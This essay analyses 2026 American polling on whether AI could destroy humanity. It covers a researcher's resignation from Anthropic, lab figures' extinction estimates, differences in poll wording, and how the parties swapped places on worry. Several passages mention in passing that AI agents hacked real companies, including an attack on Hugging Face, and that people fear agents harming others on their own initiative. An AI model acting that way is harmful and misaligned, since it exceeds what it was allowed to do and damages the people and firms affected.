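In September 2026 pollsters found that most Americans saw some risk of AI destroying humanity, but a poll had found much the same in May 2023. Many reports treated the September finding as a reaction to that month's warnings, though hardly anyone had asked an identical question shortly before and shortly after them. The clearest change is in which political camp worries more, and it began before September.

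### How one resignation became a leading story

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), describes Coxon as a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Paddo put the number of views at 169 million by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's earlier announcement of his resignation from OpenAI received.

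Researchers had left AI companies over safety before, but this time people who still worked at Anthropic agreed with the departing researcher, Coxon. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported the next morning that Evan Hubinger had said Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control.

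A few days later Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. This changed the reporters' task, because they usually set a former employee's accusation against the company's denial, and here the company largely agreed. paddo's conclusion that Amodei and Coxon never disagreed about the facts goes too far, because a forecast isn't a fact, and colleagues who agree may have relied on the same evidence and on each other.

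The wire services carried the story to newspapers that don't cover AI closely. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), by Kaitlyn Huamani of the Associated Press, connected Coxon's resignation with the summer's hacking incidents. It reported the suspicion that such warnings make AI products seem all-powerful, and Coxon's denial that this was a "marketing stunt". It mentioned the companies' planned stock market listings, so readers could judge who stood to gain. Readers learned much less about how an AI might kill anyone. Huamani also wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, mistaking views for people.

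*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) traces what followed the warnings. On 9 September *The Guardian* weighed them, drawing on the computer scientist Stuart Russell and on sceptics such as Sandra Wachter of Oxford, who called Terminator scenarios a distraction from real issues. Three days later Vox ran a headline saying that the "AI freakout" had gone mainstream. That weekend Coxon told Laura Kuenssberg on the BBC that people building AI were "genuinely frightened" and that some had looked at rural property. The detail about property, like Tristan Harris's remark in *The AI Doc* about children who won't see high school, is good evidence that some researchers are sincere, but it does little to show that they are right.

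### What a researcher means by 10 per cent

Hubinger estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at above 10 per cent. Axios reported that many people took this for either a public relations blunder or a calculated advertisement, though prominent figures had given similar numbers for years. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 per cent, and Amodei has given a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". These estimates are hard to compare because Amodei's phrase covers many outcomes that people would survive, and only Hubinger's figure has a deadline.

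Axios wrote that people inside an AI company can use a figure like 10 per cent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. To people outside, it said, the figure sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that nobody knows how to make it safe.

The first explanation could lead readers to discount the number, and they shouldn't. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that alignment will prove manageable, in which case the risk of extinction is 1 per cent. The researcher gives the other 30 per cent to alignment proving very hard, in which case the risk is 31 per cent. The overall estimate is then

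0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 31% = 10%

The 10 per cent estimate already includes the researcher's uncertainty, which affects how far it should move when evidence arrives. Convincing proof that alignment is manageable would cut the estimate to 1 per cent, and proof that alignment is unmanageable would raise it to 30 per cent.

The aircraft comparison conveys the stakes well, though it is too mild in one respect, because people can choose not to fly but can't opt out of the risk from AI. Aircraft engineers also work from tests of parts and records of past flights, so two competent teams should reach similar figures. No such records exist for superintelligent systems, and the estimates in the 2023 survey of AI researchers differed by a margin that would be alarming among engineers who had inspected the same aircraft. The comparison also leaves out the argument from competition, because an airline that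 grounds its fleet doesn't have to worry that a rival's crash will kill its customers.

Neither explanation covers what the estimate assumes. The chance of extinction if companies carry on as they are may be very different from the chance if governments have time to respond. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, made his assumption explicit in a statement that Axios quotes. He expects people to lose control permanently if someone builds superintelligence "without more robust alignment", and says that most people could then die. This is more informative than a percentage alone, because readers learn what would have to change. A reporter could have got the same kind of information from Hubinger by asking what his 10 per cent estimate assumed.

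### The longest series

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI might wipe out humanity. In April 2023, 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43 per cent that November (YouGov 2023). By late 2024 it had dropped to 36 per cent, according to the trade publication MarketingProfs.

The fall from 43 to 36 per cent is too large to be sampling error alone, given samples of 1,989 and 1,110 people. It is also hard to explain if public worry simply follows what AI can do, since the models improved throughout 2024. Extinction made fewer headlines that year than in 2023, which fits the idea that worry follows coverage, but growing familiarity with chatbots could also have reduced worry.

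YouGov's latest result, *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, shows that concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but was essentially unchanged among conservatives, at 45 and 44 per cent. Liberals are roughly a quarter of American adults, so their 19-point rise would add only about five points to the national figure if no other group changed. That would take it from 43 per cent in November 2023 to about 48 per cent, barely above its level in April 2023. This is a rough estimate, because moderates' views may have changed too. The comparison spans three years, so it can't show how much of the rise followed Coxon's post.

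The level of concern reported in these polls should not be taken literally. In its second survey of April 2023, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change, and 25 per cent of people were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion. The survey found that 46 per cent were concerned about AI ending the human race but only 43 per cent were concerned about the human race ending at all, which is inconsistent because anyone with the first concern should also have the second. Naming a cause seems to prompt some people to worry about it. Changes over time are more reliable than levels because YouGov gives each new sample the same prompt.

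### Why 53, 63 and 73 per cent are not a rising trend

Three other polls appear to show fear rising by 20 points in a year. SmarterArticles reports a Yahoo News survey from October 2025. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a survey of 2,064 adults that Public First conducted for Politico in the week after Coxon's resignation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September.

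| Poll | What people judged | Answers included | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | Very or somewhat likely | 53% |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | How great the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity | Almost certain, significant or moderate | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How concerned they are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

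Someone who agrees with Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent would probably tell Yahoo's pollster that the destruction of humanity is unlikely. The same person could tell Politico's pollster that the risk is moderate, or even significant, and tell Quinnipiac's that they are very concerned. They would then count as worried in two of the three polls, despite holding the same opinion in all three.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people whose opinions never change, 53 think AI is likely to destroy humanity. Ten think it unlikely but call the risk moderate. Another ten call the risk small but are somewhat concerned because so much is at stake. If all three pollsters questioned this group, they would publish 53, 63 and 73 per cent.

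Fear may have risen, but these polls can't show it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a fourth poll, conducted for the magazine The Argument in May and June 2026. Of the 3,008 registered voters surveyed, 27 per cent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. In date order, the four results are 53, 27, 63 and 73 per cent. Fear is unlikely to have halved over the winter and then more than doubled over the summer. The swings are more probably due to wording, since "go extinct" sounds stricter than "destroy", and to differences in the samples and available answers.

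Such high figures are not new. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported a poll that asked whether AI could threaten civilisation. That is a weaker claim than extinction, but not obviously weaker than Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten human survival".

News outlets nonetheless reported a surge in concern. SmarterArticles wrote that the September week "did move the numbers", but it relied on the Politico poll, which has no earlier reading to compare with. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented a judgement of risk as fear. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) used a stronger word, though a person can see a moderate risk of flooding in their street without being terrified. The word "now" also implies a change over time that the poll didn't measure.

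In the Politico poll, 17 per cent of Americans called it almost certain that AI will destroy humanity, a far gloomier view than Hubinger's. Another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none, as Landymore reports.

### What people fear and what they want done

Opinion changed little after the September warnings on questions similar to those pollsters had asked earlier in the year. Fifty-three per cent told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. In January, 59 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to a Fox News poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov found 63 per cent in July, before the companies' chief executives called for a slower pace, and the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found 64 per cent in October.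 Different organisations ran these polls, but a large shift in opinion between July and October should still have shown up.

The largest rise in general unease about AI came well before the warnings of September 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said it did rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023, and it was again 52 per cent in June 2026. ChatGPT had just come out when the rise began, and the extinction statement appeared before it ended, so both are possible causes.

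Many people already feared losing control of AI before September. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 67 per cent expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people could not ultimately control. In the Yahoo survey two months later, 63 per cent thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in mid-September that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative.

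When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, though, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents. The poll followed a summer in which agents had hacked real companies, and weeks of warnings about the danger they posed. Most of the September coverage was about losing control of AI, so either it didn't change which danger worried people more, or the gap had been even wider before. The difference matters for policy because misuse and loss of control need different remedies.

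Support for stopping AI development depends on which alternatives a poll offers. When Politico gave respondents two options, 48 per cent said that AI was good enough and developers should pause, while 31 per cent said development should continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continued development would probably accept something milder. CBS also found that the public wants to slow development but not stop it.

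Arguments for or against a pause in AI development may change few people's answers. In 2023 YouGov randomly assigned people to three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57 per cent when the question gave no arguments, 61 per cent when it cited technology leaders' fears, and 60 per cent when it also included critics' reply.

Large majorities support milder measures. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent of respondents thought companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. In the AP-NORC Center's October poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

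About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 per cent saw the warnings as marketing meant to make the leaders' products look powerful. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These results are compatible, since someone can believe that a chief executive is sincerely afraid and still not trust that person to handle the danger.

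Most voters in Jain's survey who considered AI a top issue did not think extinction likely, so they had some other reason for ranking it highly. Only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and about 2 per cent both did so and thought extinction likely. Another 25 per cent thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. Campaigners who assume that concern about AI means concern about extinction may therefore misread many of these voters.

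### How the parties changed places

Trump voters were more worried about AI than Biden voters in 2023, but less worried than Harris voters in September 2026. Business Insider reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 70 per cent of Trump voters and 60 per cent of Biden voters thought AI put civilisation at risk. In Politico's poll of September 2026, 70 per cent of Harris voters and 60 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The questions differ, so the figures don't show that Trump voters became less worried, and conservatives in YouGov's polling did not become less worried.

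President Trump's statements are an obvious possible cause. Asked about extinction on 11 September, he said his only concern was failing to "win AI". Two days later he blamed "very negative forces" for the alarm, and soon he was calling fears of extinction a hoax. On the other side, Senator Bernie Sanders was promoting a bill to ban superintelligence. People often adopt the views of politicians they trust on issues as unfamiliar as this one.

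The reversal began before the September remarks, so they cannot have started it. For several years, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, but Pew found the parties level by June 2025, according to prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). When YouGov asked in February and March 2026 whether people were concerned that any technology would end the human race, 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans said they were. In YouGov's July survey, 68 per cent of Democrats and 56 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly.

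The warnings may also have been less persuasive to conservatives because of who issued them. When the research firm Engagious (2026) tested campaign messages in August, its first round gave warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. News coverage in September relied heavily on the same kind of speaker. Engagious also found that people supported all six of its proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

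Another possible political explanation is that people fear a powerful technology more when they distrust the government that would have to control it. This doesn't require anyone to listen to a party leader, and it would explain why Trump voters were more worried in 2023, under a Democratic president, and Harris voters in 2026, under Trump. It also fits Pew's finding that supporters of the two parties were about equally worried five months after Trump took office. It fits YouGov's series less well, because conservatives should have become less worried under a president they like. Their worry may have fallen and then risen again over the summer, but no published figure shows this.

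Partisanship explains only part of people's views. Most Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk even while Trump was dismissing it, and slightly more of them wanted to pause development (44 per cent) than to continue it (40 per cent). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI, whereas on a fully partisan issue most people would trust their own side.

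### Coverage, the hack and personal experience

The amount of coverage cannot easily explain why only liberals became more worried. Up to October 2024, right-wing American outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-wing ones. That may have changed by September 2026, when conservative sites such as Townhall were calling the "rogue AI" scare overblown, but nobody seems to have measured whether it did.

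The attack on Hugging Face poses a similar difficulty. A real hack is evidence regardless of party, so it should have raised concern among conservatives too, unless they doubted the reports. Its effect is also nearly impossible to separate from the effect of the coverage, because almost everyone who knows about the attack learned of it from the news.

Using AI could make people more or less worried about it. In April 2023, 63 per cent of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never did. Age may explain some of this gap, because adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65, and younger people also use AI more. YouGov (2026) found in March that 28 per cent of very conservative Americans regularly used AI, compared with 18 per cent of very liberal ones. If regular use still went with more worry,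 conservatives should be the more worried group, which is the opposite of the recent pattern. Using AI may now reassure people, or worried liberals may avoid it.

Better data could separate these explanations, because they imply changes at different times and among different people. If the hack mattered most, concern should have jumped in late July in both parties. If the September coverage mattered most, concern should have jumped after 8 September among people who follow the news closely. Personal use should change opinion gradually, mainly among people whose habits changed, and statements by party leaders should push the two parties apart soon afterward.

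Some of the necessary surveys may already exist. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a survey of 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. If the interviews were spread evenly, about 2,900 people answered before that day and 2,200 on or after it. That would be enough to detect a jump of roughly three percentage points on any question about losing control. The two groups might differ in other ways, since online surveys often reach the easiest people to recruit first, but researchers can adjust for age, party and education.

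The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) could also show how opinion changed after the warnings, and in which groups, by running a third round of its survey. It asked the same core questions in February and March and again in June and July, and breaks down the answers by party, age and use of AI. Questioning the same people again would give stronger evidence, because a group's average can change when different people answer.

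Researchers could test the effect of party leaders by randomly showing some people Trump's "hoax" remark and others a Republican senator's warning before asking about extinction. If Republicans' answers hardly differed between the two groups, the remark would be a poor explanation for their lack of alarm.

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* shows that worry also grew in Britain, where Trump leads no party, so American party politics can't be the whole explanation. This is a rougher test, though, because Britons had seen Coxon on the BBC and read about the same hack, and worry about AI's impact includes worry about jobs.

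No pollster appears to have repeated a question about extinction between October and early December 2026. If Quinnipiac asked its September question again, the answers would show whether the concern had lasted after the story left the front pages.
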